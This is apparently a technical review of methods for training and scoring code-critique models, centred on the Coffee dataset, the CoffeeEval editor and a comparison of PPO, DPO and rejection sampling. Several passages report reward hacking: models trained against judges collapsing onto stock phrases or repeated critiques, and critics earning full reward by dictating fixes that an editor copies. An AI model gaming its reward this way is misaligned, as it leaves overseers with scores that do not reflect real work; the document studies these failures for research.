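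A language model's judgement of a critique is easier to get, because it needs no editor and no tests. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares GPT-4 with human experts on 150 pieces of feedback from a beginners' programming course. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 on whether the feedback found every issue, 0.40 on whether it avoided invented ones, and only 0.22 on whether it found at least one. GPT-4 was also more generous than the experts. A judge has to understand a bug before it can tell whether a critique explains it correctly, and models often fail to. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common reason models approved faulty functions was that they had missed the wrong behaviour (37%).

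Tests and model judges can disagree about the same critique. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real project. A human reviewer wanted a database field to hold text of any length instead of at most 200 characters. The coding tool Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. A model judge classified the two comments as raising the same concern, but the revision based on Claude Code's comment failed the test. That revision deserved to fail because it left the problem in place. However, the test searches the source code for the name of the unlimited field type, so it would also fail a revision that solved the problem another way.

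Judges are also easier to game. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model against a judge that tended to approve stock opening phrases. 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Rewards for similarity to human critiques can also be gamed. The model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) learned to write far too many critiques so that some would match the human ones. After the team changed the similarity measure, it learned to repeat the same critique.

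People can judge both whether a critique is clear and whether it is right, but they are slow and often disagree. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* reports that two annotators' rubric scores for the same 50 items had a correlation of only 0.15. Two annotators who only had to mark sentences that contained invented content agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.69.

The number of ratings needed is an even bigger obstacle. Xie and colleagues trained on 18,820 problems, with four programs per problem, eight critiques per program and two passes over the data, which makes about 1.2 million critiques. Paying people to rate that many would be too expensive, so developers usually train a reward model on a smaller set of human ratings and use it to score the critiques, as OpenAI did for its code critic, CriticGPT.

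### The Coffee dataset

To test a scoring method, researchers need critiques known to be right or wrong. The Coffee dataset, on which Moon and colleagues trained their SFT critic, also contains wrong critiques, which were generated using programmers' submission histories. Suppose somebody submits two wrong programs before the programming site accepts a third. GPT-3.5-Turbo bases the right critique of the first program on the third, and the wrong critique on the second. For the wrong critique, the model is prompted to assume that the second program is fully correct, which should make the bad advice sound as confident as the good.

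The 44,782 instances cover 742 problems, or about 60 per problem. The problems are split equally among five difficulty levels, from beginner to expert. Chae and colleagues also found that wrong programs written by people vary more than those written by ChatGPT or GPT-4, so training a critic on the human-written programs exposes it to a wider range of bugs.

The labels are imperfect, so even a perfect scoring method would disagree with some of them. If the first program has two bugs and the second submission fixes one of them, the "wrong" critique describes a real bug. The critiques labeled right have faults too. Human raters gave 100 of them an average of 3.88 out of 5, and 31% of the individual ratings were 3 or lower.

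The programming site keeps its tests private, so the team had to create new ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced inputs for each problem, and the accepted program supplied the expected outputs. Dropping inputs that caused errors left an average of 35.5 tests per problem. Taking the outputs from an accepted program avoids a common fault of machine-written tests, which is that they reject correct solutions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

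Chae and colleagues ran 200 wrong programs on these tests, and none passed them all. The true share of wrong programs that pass every test is therefore below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, at least for mistakes that people make. However, the average wrong program passed 34% of its tests, so if the reward is the share of tests passed, a critique that leads to no change in the program can get a third of the full score.

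### CoffeeEval and the editor that follows bad advice

As the editor, GPT-4-Turbo repaired 53.0% of the programs after reading a right critique and 51.8% after reading a wrong one. Because the critique's correctness made so little difference, a critic trained on these results would be rewarded little more for finding the real bug than for missing it. Chae and colleagues attribute this to code models being trained on correct programs, so that they tend towards correct code regardless of the critique.

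Their solution, CoffeeEval, is an editor that has learned to make bad edits. They fine-tuned the open model DeepSeek-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, on both halves of the Coffee dataset:

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{\text{right}} \log p_\phi(y^* \mid q, y, c^*) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \log p_\phi(\tilde{y} \mid q, y, \tilde{c})$$

Here $c^*$ is the right critique, $y^*$ is the accepted program, $\tilde{c}$ is the wrong critique, and $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong program it leads to. The first phase of training put a label in front of each target program to mark it as correct or wrong. The second phase repeated the training without the labels, so the editor had to rely on the critique. The CoffeeEval score of a critique is the share of tests that this editor's revision passes.

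To validate the score, Chae and colleagues gave each editor correct and incorrect critiques from held-out problems and counted a repair as successful if the repaired program passed every test. They also had two models rate the critiques directly on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scoring method | Repaired after right critique | Repaired after wrong critique | F1 | Correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
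| GPT-4-Turbo as editor | 53.0% | 51.8% | 51.8 | 0.012 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as editor | 43.4% | 33.6% | 49.0 | 0.101 |
| DeepSeek-Coder as editor | 36.0% | 28.8% | 43.7 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained without wrong critiques | 36.4% | 28.4% | 44.2 | 0.085 |
| CoffeeEval | 52.0% | 28.4% | 57.7 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct rating | – | – | – | 0.135 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct rating | – | – | – | −0.172 |

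CoffeeEval has by far the largest gap between right and wrong critiques, at 23.6 points. Training the editor on bad advice widened the gap entirely by increasing repairs after right critiques, from 36.4% to 52.0%. The repair rate after wrong critiques stayed at 28.4%, although the training was supposed to stop those repairs. My best reading of the two rows is that the contrast between good and bad advice taught the editor to use the critique at all, whereas examples of good advice alone did not.

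The F1 of 57.7 is lower than the 66.7 that a scorer would reach by approving every critique, with equal numbers of right and wrong critiques. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of successful repairs that followed a right critique) and recall (the share of right critiques that led to a successful repair). Accuracy is easier to interpret. CoffeeEval's pass/fail verdict agrees with the label 62% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo's 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

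CoffeeEval's correlation of 0.149 is hardly better than the 0.135 for GPT-4-Turbo's direct ratings. Even with 1,000 critiques, the standard error of such a correlation would be about 0.03, so the difference doesn't show that scoring critiques with tests is better than asking a model to rate them. But the published figure may be too low. Calculating the correlation from the repair rates alone gives 0.24 for CoffeeEval, and the same calculation reproduces the published values for the other four editors. With either figure, most of the variation in the score comes from something other than whether the critique is right.

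A repair can fail because of the editor rather than the critique. CoffeeEval's editor failed to repair 48% of the programs even with a correct critique. Stronger models fail less often at this step, at least on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models reviewed short Python and Java functions, explained any bug and wrote a fix. When the models correctly rejected a program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, according to model judges that didn't see the fixes. The fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of these reviews, and in 85.1% on the subset with the strictest tests. A score based on the repair would have marked at least 6% of these reviews as failures even though the diagnosis was right. Almost none of the explanations were wrong, so the experiment can't show how often a current model writes a working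 fix despite a wrong explanation.

### Training on a weak signal

Such a signal harms each training method differently. The calculations below use CoffeeEval's repair rates with a pass/fail reward and treat the Coffee labels as correct.

Rejection sampling trains the critic on wrong critiques that happened to lead to a repair. If half of a critic's critiques are right, 65% of those that lead to a repair are right, and the other 35% are wrong but still go into the training set as good examples. On a harder bug, where only one critique in ten is right, 17% of those that lead to a repair are right. Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a right critique by 52.0/28.4, or 1.83, so it would take four perfect rounds to get from one in ten to more than half. With GPT-4-Turbo as the editor, it would take 96 rounds.

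Some of the preference pairs used to train the critic with DPO are backwards. When one critique in a pair is right, the other is wrong, and only one leads to a repair, the right one leads to the repair 73% of the time. The other 27% of these pairs teach the critic to prefer the wrong critique. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO treats every comparison as correct, and proposes estimating a reliability weight for each pair during training. The win rate of its language model did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, instead treat each pair as correct, reversed or tied, depending on how strongly the model in training already favours one response. Their method beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best correction. Both methods address general preference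 data, but such corrections seem worthwhile at an error rate of 27%.

For PPO and GRPO, the gap between the two repair rates matters most. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a faulty pass/fail reward and define

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good output}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad output})$$

The average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Training improves the model if J is positive, does not improve it if J is zero, and makes it worse if J is negative. If half the critiques are right, CoffeeEval's J of 0.236 gives about a quarter of the difference in average advantage that a perfect reward would give, and GPT-4-Turbo's J of 0.012 gives about 1%.

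Rad and colleagues predict that a model with a positive J learns more slowly than one trained on clean rewards but eventually gets as good, though real training runs end before that. Gupta and Joshi report figures from these experiments, which trained a small model to write Python. With J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

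Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for errors when they flipped test results at random while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. Flipping the results for a whole group of answers 30% of the time lowered performance by about 2 points, and flipping them 40% of the time lowered it substantially. A J of 0.236 corresponds to flipping 38% of the verdicts. The editor's luck also varies between critiques in the same group, and errors that varied within a group did more harm. Flipping the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The peak score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared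 with 0.900 with real tests.

All of this assumes that the goal is a correct critique. A team that only wants working programs from one editor could count a wrong critique as a success if it leads to a repair. But correctness matters once a different editor or a person has to use the critique.

Whether a critic can learn to cause the errors matters more than how many there are. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that a model can trigger at will may stall or ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a reward that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. An editor's lucky repair is a random error, but a critic also has one dependable way to score well without explaining the bug.

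### A critic that dictates the answer

The critic can write the corrected program itself and tell the editor to use it. The editor copies the code, the tests pass, and the critique earns the full reward. The outcome reward doesn't distinguish this critique from a good explanation.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often copying happens. Their editor is a coding agent, a model that works on a reported issue in a real software project by running commands and editing files. Every five or ten steps, a critic reads the agent's progress and comments on it. In the copying test, the critic was Claude Opus 4.6, which was given one of two prompts. The detailed prompt allowed specific instructions, including code. The high-level prompt banned code, commands and technical suggestions.

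When the critic commented every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the critic in 23 of 50 cases with detailed critiques and in 1 of 50 with high-level ones. With comments every ten steps, the counts were 10 of 49 and 0 of 49. The agent also resolved more issues with detailed critiques, 32 of 50 against 22 of 50, so a reward based on outcomes would favour a critic that supplies code for the agent to copy.

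In one case, the agent was fixing a checkbox in the web framework Django that changed settings it shared with other checkboxes. The critic supplied the old and new versions of the function. The agent copied the new one as its entire patch, and the tests passed. In another case, the critic did not settle on whether to extend existing code or add a new class. The agent chose the class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed. Supplying code for the agent to copy works only if the critic can produce the correct fix, which is unlikely when a small critic advises a larger model.

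Gandhi and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to copying, but the two prompts differ in other ways. Under the high-level prompt, the critic must keep its comments short and assume that the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem. High-level critiques, which don't dictate code, still produced more than half of the gain that detailed ones did. Of the benchmark's 500 issues, the agent Qwen3-32B resolved 8.8% alone, 26.8% with high-level critiques and 40.6% with detailed ones.

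The usual remedy is to ban solutions in the critic's prompt. Xie and colleagues instruct their critic, "Do NOT provide direct solutions." Their reward does not enforce this, and a critic can obey the ban on code and still spell out the solution in words. One of their sample critiques names the data structure to use and lays out the algorithm in five steps. Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics only on high-level critiques, but these still name files and line numbers and tell the agent how to make an edit. A count of copied lines does not detect such advice.

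There may be no clear line to enforce between explaining a bug and giving the fix. The right critique of the three-numbers function is that the loop should start at index 0 instead of 1, which is both the explanation and the complete fix. For a one-line bug, a critic can hardly give one without the other. The difference is clearer for a bug that takes forty lines to repair.

Freezing the editor keeps it from learning a private language with the critic, but it can still copy what it is given, as the agents of Gandhi and colleagues did. An editor trained to follow advice, like CoffeeEval's, might well copy more. A more direct check would be to delete all code from the critique, give the rest to the editor and see whether the repair still works. This would adapt Farrag's approach of removing the code before judging the explanation.

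### What passing tests leave out

Even an honest critique can lead to a program that passes its tests but is worse in other ways. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their reward ignores efficiency and readability. Tests can also miss security flaws, because a program can return the expected output for every test input and still be open to an attack that no test covers.

Xie and colleagues found that programs ran out of time more often after revision with their trained critic. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the share that timed out rose from 10.54% to 16.61%, although the share of correct programs rose too. With GPT-4o as the critic, the share that timed out fell to 8.93%. They suggest that their critic leads to more comprehensive solutions, which take longer to run. One of their sample critiques points to a simpler cause. The program counts certain substrings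 in two quick passes, but counts some of them twice. The critic recommends nested loops that examine every possible substring. That would give the right count, but the work would grow at least with the square of the string's length. If the tests use only short strings, the critic gets as much reward for this advice as for recommending a fast solution.

Invented bugs in correct code are harder to detect from the reward, and training on the Coffee dataset can't penalise them at all because Coffee contains only wrong programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that asking for more elaborate reviews can make this worse. Farrag repeated the study with newer models. Under the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs when they had to explain and fix any bug, compared with an average of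 60.7% in the original results.

Errors in the benchmark caused much of the remainder. The code meant to verify the MBPP programs defined its tests but never ran them, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also explained and fixed any bug they reported. Some of these fixes broke correct programs.

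Adding correct programs to the training data only partly helps, because a critique that invents a bug still earns the full reward if the editor ignores the bug and leaves the program working. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics rewarded only according to the revised answer drifted to one of two extremes, depending on the exact reward. Some became so cautious that they encouraged the editor to change nothing, and others became so aggressive that they risked breaking correct answers. *Critique-RL* attributes this to rewards that measure whether a critique helps but not whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones.

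When tests exist, it is easy to score separately whether a critic can tell if a program is correct. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) does this by comparing the feedback's verdict on a program with the program's test results. This check doesn't use an editor, so lucky repairs and repairs dictated by the critique can't affect the score. However, it doesn't measure whether the critic found the right bug.

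## The direct comparison of PPO, DPO and rejection sampling

Chae and colleagues used the Coffee dataset and CoffeeEval to compare rejection sampling, DPO and PPO directly, and found that PPO produced the best critic. Every critic started from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, which they had first trained on the dataset's critiques with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

This appears to be the only published experiment that trains a code critic with all three methods. It dates from November 2024 and uses models from that year or earlier. Newer experiments each leave out at least one of the methods. *Critique-RL* includes repeated rejection sampling and PPO but not DPO, and its critics review mathematics. Three others don't train a critic with PPO. Yu and colleagues compare their squared-error method with DPO, Gandhi and colleagues apply DPO to a critic already trained with SFT,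 and *DPO-F+* (2025) compares DPO with a modified version of DPO.

### Five ways to train the same critic

For rejection sampling, the SFT critic generated ten critiques of each faulty program. CoffeeEval scored them, and the critic was then trained further with SFT on the highest-scoring ones.

DPO needs pairs of critiques, and Chae and colleagues built them in three ways:

- Best against worst uses the same procedure as rejection sampling to draw and score ten critiques, but pairs the highest-scored critique with the lowest-scored one.
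- Right against wrong takes both critiques from the Coffee dataset, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had written a right and a wrong critique of the same program. The critic writes nothing for these pairs, and no editor has to run.
- Teacher against student prefers a critique by GPT-3.5-Turbo to one by the SFT critic, without checking which of the two is better.

PPO used CoffeeEval as its reward. The critic kept writing new critiques as it improved, and each one had to go through the editor and the tests. This required so many editor runs that an expensive commercial model would have been impractical, which is one reason Chae and colleagues built CoffeeEval on a small open model.

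| Critic | Who writes the critiques | What decides which is better | Critiques scored per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | SFT critic | CoffeeEval | 10, before training |
| DPO, best against worst | SFT critic | CoffeeEval | 10, before training |
| DPO, right against wrong | GPT-3.5-Turbo | labels in the dataset | none |
| DPO, teacher against student | GPT-3.5-Turbo and SFT critic | the teacher always wins | none |
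| PPO | critic in training | CoffeeEval | new ones throughout training |

### The order of the results

PPO did best. Among the DPO critics, the one trained on best-against-worst pairs did best, the one trained on right-against-wrong pairs was close behind, and the one trained on teacher-against-student pairs was clearly worse. The paper shows the scores in a chart, and its text gives only their order. Rejection sampling did worse than PPO and probably also worse than the best DPO critic. Chae and colleagues report that PPO and DPO both improved critiques more than rejection sampling did in a later test with repeated editing, which they call consistent with their main results.

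The cleanest comparison in the experiment is between rejection sampling and DPO with best-against-worst pairs. Both methods start from the same SFT critic and use the same score to choose from ten of its critiques. The main difference is that DPO also trains the critic against the worst critique. If DPO's lead is real, it suggests that failed critiques contain useful information that rejection sampling discards. That would fit the theory, in which failures matter more when the data are fixed.

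It is more surprising that best against worst did slightly better than right against wrong, because CoffeeEval is an unreliable judge of whether a critique is right. Suppose that half of the SFT critic's critiques are right, and that each pair consists of a preferred critique that led to a full repair and a rejected one that didn't. At CoffeeEval's repair rates, the preferred critique would be right and the rejected one wrong in only 39% of the pairs. The reverse would be true in 14%, and in the remaining 47% both critiques would be right or both wrong. If the dataset's labels are correct, the preferred critique is right and the rejected one wrong in every right-against-wrong pair.

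One explanation is that the critic learns more from its own mistakes than from mistakes that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote on request. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected critique, which has little effect if the critic would rarely have written it. Another is that CoffeeEval may select critiques that are easy for an editor to follow. Such critiques also do well on the final test, which counts repaired programs and doesn't check the critique itself.

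Chae and colleagues suspect that training on pairs that prefer the teacher's critique to the student's did badly because the teacher's critique is not always better. When both critiques are right, the pair contains no information about how to find the bug. The critic can still lower its loss by sounding more like the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, but SFT on the teacher's critiques had already taught it that.

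An SFT critic trained on the Coffee dataset gave more helpful critiques than one trained on Code-Feedback, the older dataset behind OpenCodeInterpreter. All five critics therefore had a better starting point than SFT on Code-Feedback would have given them.

### How much the PPO critic helps

With DeepSeek-Coder as the editor, critiques from the PPO critic raised pass@1 from 60.4% to 73.8% on HumanEvalFix and from 33.8% to 47.2% on the 180 held-out problems from the Coffee data. Both gains are 13.4 points, or 22 more functions repaired on HumanEvalFix and 24 more programs on the Coffee problems.

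These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Each is about 2.6 standard errors above zero, even with the unpaired formula, which gives a standard error of 5.1 points. But neither benchmark can measure whether the critic also reports bugs in correct programs.

Chae and colleagues compared the PPO critic with several other sources of feedback:

- With self-feedback, the editor critiques the program itself before revising it. Open models struggled to write helpful critiques this way.
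- With execution feedback, the editor sees the results of running the program, such as error messages, and no model writes a critique. This improved every open editor in the study, so a critic has to beat it to be worth the trouble.
- With critiques from GPT-4-Turbo, the results were comparable to those with the PPO critic, which is a much smaller open model.
- With critiques from OpenCodeInterpreter, the editor did worse than with the PPO critic on both benchmarks. The PPO critic's lead is 9.2 points on HumanEvalFix and 16.7 on the Coffee problems, and only the second is significant without a paired comparison.

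The team considered two more benchmarks, DebugBench and CodeEditorBench, but rejected them partly because some of their reference solutions failed the tests. They also checked the Coffee programs for lines copied from HumanEval, the source of the HumanEvalFix functions, and found that most programs shared no lines with it.

On HumanEvalFix, the PPO critic helped most with missing logic and misused functions, where an explanation in words can be especially useful. It did slightly worse on wrong values, which would include a loop starting at 1 instead of 0. Chae and colleagues suggest that the artificial bugs in HumanEvalFix differ from the human mistakes in the training data. The benchmark has six bug types, averaging about 27 functions each, so a small difference on one type could easily be chance.

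### Human ratings and example critiques

An editor's success is only indirect evidence that a critique is right, so Chae and colleagues also asked people. Three raters scored each critique from 1 to 5 on how accurately it identified the errors and on how well its suggested corrections would work. The raters came from a pool of 186 crowd workers who had passed a Python test, and the sample covered 100 faulty programs. (The appendix says that these programs came from the Coffee test problems, while the caption of the results chart says HumanEvalFix.)

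The raters found the PPO critic's critiques more helpful and informative than those of the baselines, including the SFT critic. This is the best evidence that PPO taught the critic something about debugging and didn't only adapt it to CoffeeEval's editor. But the raters did not score the critics trained with DPO or rejection sampling, so among the training methods, the ratings support PPO only over SFT.

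The published examples suggest that PPO training reduced the critic's unnecessary advice. The SFT critic's critiques look plausible but include such advice, which can lead the editor to change parts of the program that were fine, while the PPO critic concentrates on the faulty part. CoffeeEval would give higher scores to critiques without unnecessary advice, because bad advice can make the revised program fail its tests. However, these are selected examples, and Chae and colleagues did not count how often each critic gives unnecessary advice.

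In other examples, the PPO critic includes corrected code in its critique. Chae and colleagues present this as useful in practice, and it is for somebody who just wants a working program. However, it complicates the comparison of training methods, because PPO has more chances than one round of rejection sampling to reinforce critiques that earn a higher reward by supplying code. Nobody has measured how much code each of the five critics supplies, so copying that code could account for some of PPO's lead.

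### Why PPO may have won

In this experiment, the PPO run produced a better critic than the DPO runs or the single round of rejection sampling. Chae and colleagues hypothesize that this is because online methods such as PPO keep updating the model they learn from, while DPO learns from a fixed initial model. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

(They write that PPO updates the "reference model". In standard PPO, the reference model in the KL penalty stays fixed, and it is the model writing the critiques that changes. The hypothesis makes most sense as a claim about fresh critiques.)

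The hypothesis is consistent with the theoretical argument for training on fresh critiques. But PPO also differed from the other methods in how many critiques it could learn from and how it used their scores, and either difference could give it a lead.

Rejection sampling and best-against-worst DPO had ten scored critiques per program, while PPO kept scoring new critiques throughout training. For the harder bug in the earlier example, which had a 5% success rate, increasing the number of samples from ten to forty would raise the chance of at least one success from 40% to 87%. Sampling forty critiques from the fixed SFT critic would therefore give rejection sampling far more successes to train on, without any online updating.

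Chae and colleagues ran only one round of rejection sampling, but the method can be repeated. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, repeated rejection sampling on fresh answers nearly matched PPO.

*Critique-RL* offers a comparison that is closer to the present one, because it trains critics. One of its baselines repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on its own critiques, keeping those that led to a correct revision. Another trains the critic with PPO. The two methods were tested with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems:

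| Model and test set | Repeated rejection sampling | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 44.4% | 44.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| 3B, AQuA | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| 7B, MATH | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| 7B, AQuA | 57.9% | 63.4% |

PPO's average lead is 0.6 points, and it comes entirely from AQuA, in the last row. AQuA has only about 250 test questions, so under the unpaired formula its 5.5-point gap could be due to chance. If the same holds for code critics, several rounds of rejection sampling would remove much of PPO's lead over the single round. But mathematics may differ from code, and neither experiment includes a single round of rejection sampling, so the effect of the repetition is unknown.

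PPO can use every graded score from CoffeeEval, whereas rejection sampling trains only on the top critique and best-against-worst DPO trains only on the top and bottom ones. This advantage does not depend on using fresh critiques, because a fixed-data method could use the graded scores too, as the squared-error loss of Yu and colleagues does.

### A related experiment with equal sampling

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) ran a version of the missing control on a related task in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faulty Python functions without a critic, while changing as little code as possible. For rejection sampling and DPO, the starting model wrote eight repairs per program. Rejection sampling trained the model on the three working repairs with the smallest edits, while DPO trained it to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit to the one with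 the largest. For reinforcement learning, they used a method similar to GRPO and sampled sixteen repairs per program.

On 400 programs with types of bugs not seen in training, rejection sampling repaired 78.0%, DPO 78.7% and reinforcement learning 78.2%. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so this is a tie. Reinforcement learning made much smaller edits, with unnecessary change averaging 0.050 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.092 for DPO and 0.107 for rejection sampling. Zhu and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they gave reinforcement learning the same sampling budget as the other methods, eight candidates.

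Extra samples therefore don't explain the smaller edits in that experiment. But reinforcement learning had no advantage in fixing unfamiliar bugs, which is closer to what the Coffee comparison measures. The result can't settle the question for critic models, partly because rejection sampling and DPO trained only on repairs that passed the tests, while reinforcement learning also penalised failed repairs.

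### Noise, model size and the choice of editor

The order of the critics could also be partly due to chance. The PPO critic's score has a standard error of about 3.7 points on the Coffee problems and about 3.4 on HumanEvalFix. On the Coffee problems, a gap between two critics has to be about 7 points to be significant, even in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5. The gain over no critique is well above that, but this doesn't show that a lead over the next-best critic is significant.

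Chae and colleagues compared five critics, which makes a lucky winner more likely. If all five were equally good, PPO would still come first one time in five. Assuming the same correlation of 0.5, luck alone would put the best of the five about 3 points above their average on the Coffee problems. PPO's first place fits a theoretical prediction, so it is more credible than a surprise winner would be, but the theory doesn't predict how large the lead should be.

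They report no repeated training runs either, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. More test problems would not reduce this uncertainty, because every problem would test the same trained critic.

All the critics had the same size and architecture, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A stronger starting critic might find the right bug in most of its first ten critiques, so one round of rejection sampling would have plenty of good examples and PPO might add little. With a weaker critic, PPO might not find enough successful critiques to learn from. The experiment tests one level of starting ability between these extremes, and code models have improved a lot since 2024.

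The choice of editor may also favour PPO. CoffeeEval's editor is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder, and the main evaluation uses DeepSeek-Coder itself. A critic that trains against this editor for longer has more chance to learn which phrasings the model follows. The resulting gain would help anyone who uses DeepSeek-Coder, but it would not mean that PPO is better at teaching a critic to find bugs. Right-against-wrong DPO never trained against CoffeeEval, yet it came close to the best DPO critic.

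### An experiment that could identify the cause

To find out why PPO won, a new experiment would have to give every method the same number of scored critiques. Suppose the budget is forty per faulty program. The comparison could then include:

- rejection sampling from forty critiques by the SFT critic;
- rejection sampling in four rounds of ten, with the latest critic writing each batch;
- DPO on pairs from forty critiques by the SFT critic;
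- online DPO in four rounds of ten, again with the latest critic writing each batch;
- PPO with forty critiques spread over training.

If a single round with forty critiques matched PPO, PPO's original lead probably came from the larger number of samples. If only the four-round versions matched it, fresh critiques would be the likely cause, as Chae and colleagues suggest. If online DPO matched it but repeated rejection sampling didn't, training against failures would probably matter too. PPO would have to beat all four versions to show that its way of using the scores gives it an advantage.

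Each method would need several training runs. If a method's score typically varies by 2 points from one random seed to another, the gap between two single runs varies by 2.8 points for that reason alone. Averaging five runs per method would cut this to 1.3 points. Each method would also need a similar amount of tuning, since a badly chosen learning rate could lower the score more than the wrong algorithm would.

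The test set would also have to be larger. Detecting a true gap of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 780 problems, assuming a paired comparison, the same correlation of 0.5 and no variation between runs. That is more than four times the size of the Coffee test. New problems would help more than extra faulty programs for the same problems, because programs for one problem tend to be similarly hard to repair.

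Finally, the experiment should test the critics with an editor from a different model family. If PPO's lead disappeared, its critic had probably adapted to DeepSeek-Coder. The experiment should also repeat the original comparison with all code removed from the critiques, because losing the lead there would probably mean that the editor had been copying repairs from them. Researchers could start on both checks without training anything, because the Coffee-Gym team has published the weights of its PPO critic.

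## Partial comparisons from other critic-training experiments

Outside Coffee-Gym, the best evidence that reinforcement learning improves a code critic comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared GRPO with SFT alone. Other teams have compared DPO with SFT, two ways of scoring critiques, or a trained critic with the best critiques from an untrained one. None of these experiments is enough to rank PPO, DPO and rejection sampling, but they help separate the effect of the training method from that of the reward.

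### GRPO after supervised fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL. They started with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and had it write example critiques using hints based on test results. The hint was to give brief praise if the program had passed every test and to recommend starting over if it had failed every test. If the program had passed only some tests, the hint included a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The team removed critiques that mentioned the hint and trained the critic to write the rest without seeing any test results. They then used GRPO to train it on new critiques, with a pass/fail reward from the tests.

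These are the results on CodeContests after one editing round, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the editor:

| Source of feedback | Pass@1 | Corrections | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| SFT critic | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GRPO critic | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
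| GPT-4o as critic | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

SFT failed to teach the critic to write as if it had seen the test results. After GRPO, however, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them.

Nearly two thirds of GRPO's 3.4-point gain over SFT came from fewer regressions, and the rest from more corrections. GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more corrections than the GRPO critic's, but also to more than twice as many regressions. The benchmarks in Coffee-Gym contain only wrong programs, so they would not have measured most of GRPO's gain over SFT.

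These percentages come from small counts. CodeContests has 165 test problems, and the scores average five random seeds, for 825 programs in total. Of these, 65 were correct at first. The editor broke 25 of them after reading the SFT critic's advice and 7 after reading the GRPO critic's. The 65 programs are not independent tests, because they could come from as few as 13 problems. If all five attempts at each problem succeeded or failed together, the unpaired standard error of the gap in pass@1 would be 3.3 points, about as large as the gap itself. The true error is probably smaller. The GRPO critic also beat the untrained critic by about one point on both LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

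Xie and colleagues kept critiques for CTRL's SFT stage whether or not they led to a successful revision, so that stage was not a form of rejection sampling. *Critique-RL* does filter its SFT critiques by revision success. Adding that filter to CTRL would have shown how much of GRPO's gain a single round of selection could achieve.

### Fewer false alarms and less harmful advice

Each CTRL critique ends with a verdict on whether the program is correct, and editing stops if the verdict is positive. Regressions could therefore have fallen because the critic flagged fewer correct programs as wrong, or because its advice was less likely to break the ones it flagged. The published verdict scores suggest that both happened.

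Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, the F1 score of the verdicts was 61.2 for the untrained critic, 68.6 after SFT and 69.1 after GRPO. At first sight, GRPO hardly changed the critic's judgement. But the separate scores for the two classes imply a large shift in which mistakes it made:

| Critic | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Flagged correct programs that the editor then broke |
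|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66% | 19% | 68% |
| SFT | 37% | 4% | 61% |
| GRPO | 63% | 10% | 29% |

(These figures are estimates from the F1 scores and the share of correct programs. They assume that the paper has swapped the labels of the two classes. It gives the SFT critic an F1 of 95.5 on correct programs and 41.3 on wrong ones, which is impossible when only 8% of programs are correct.)

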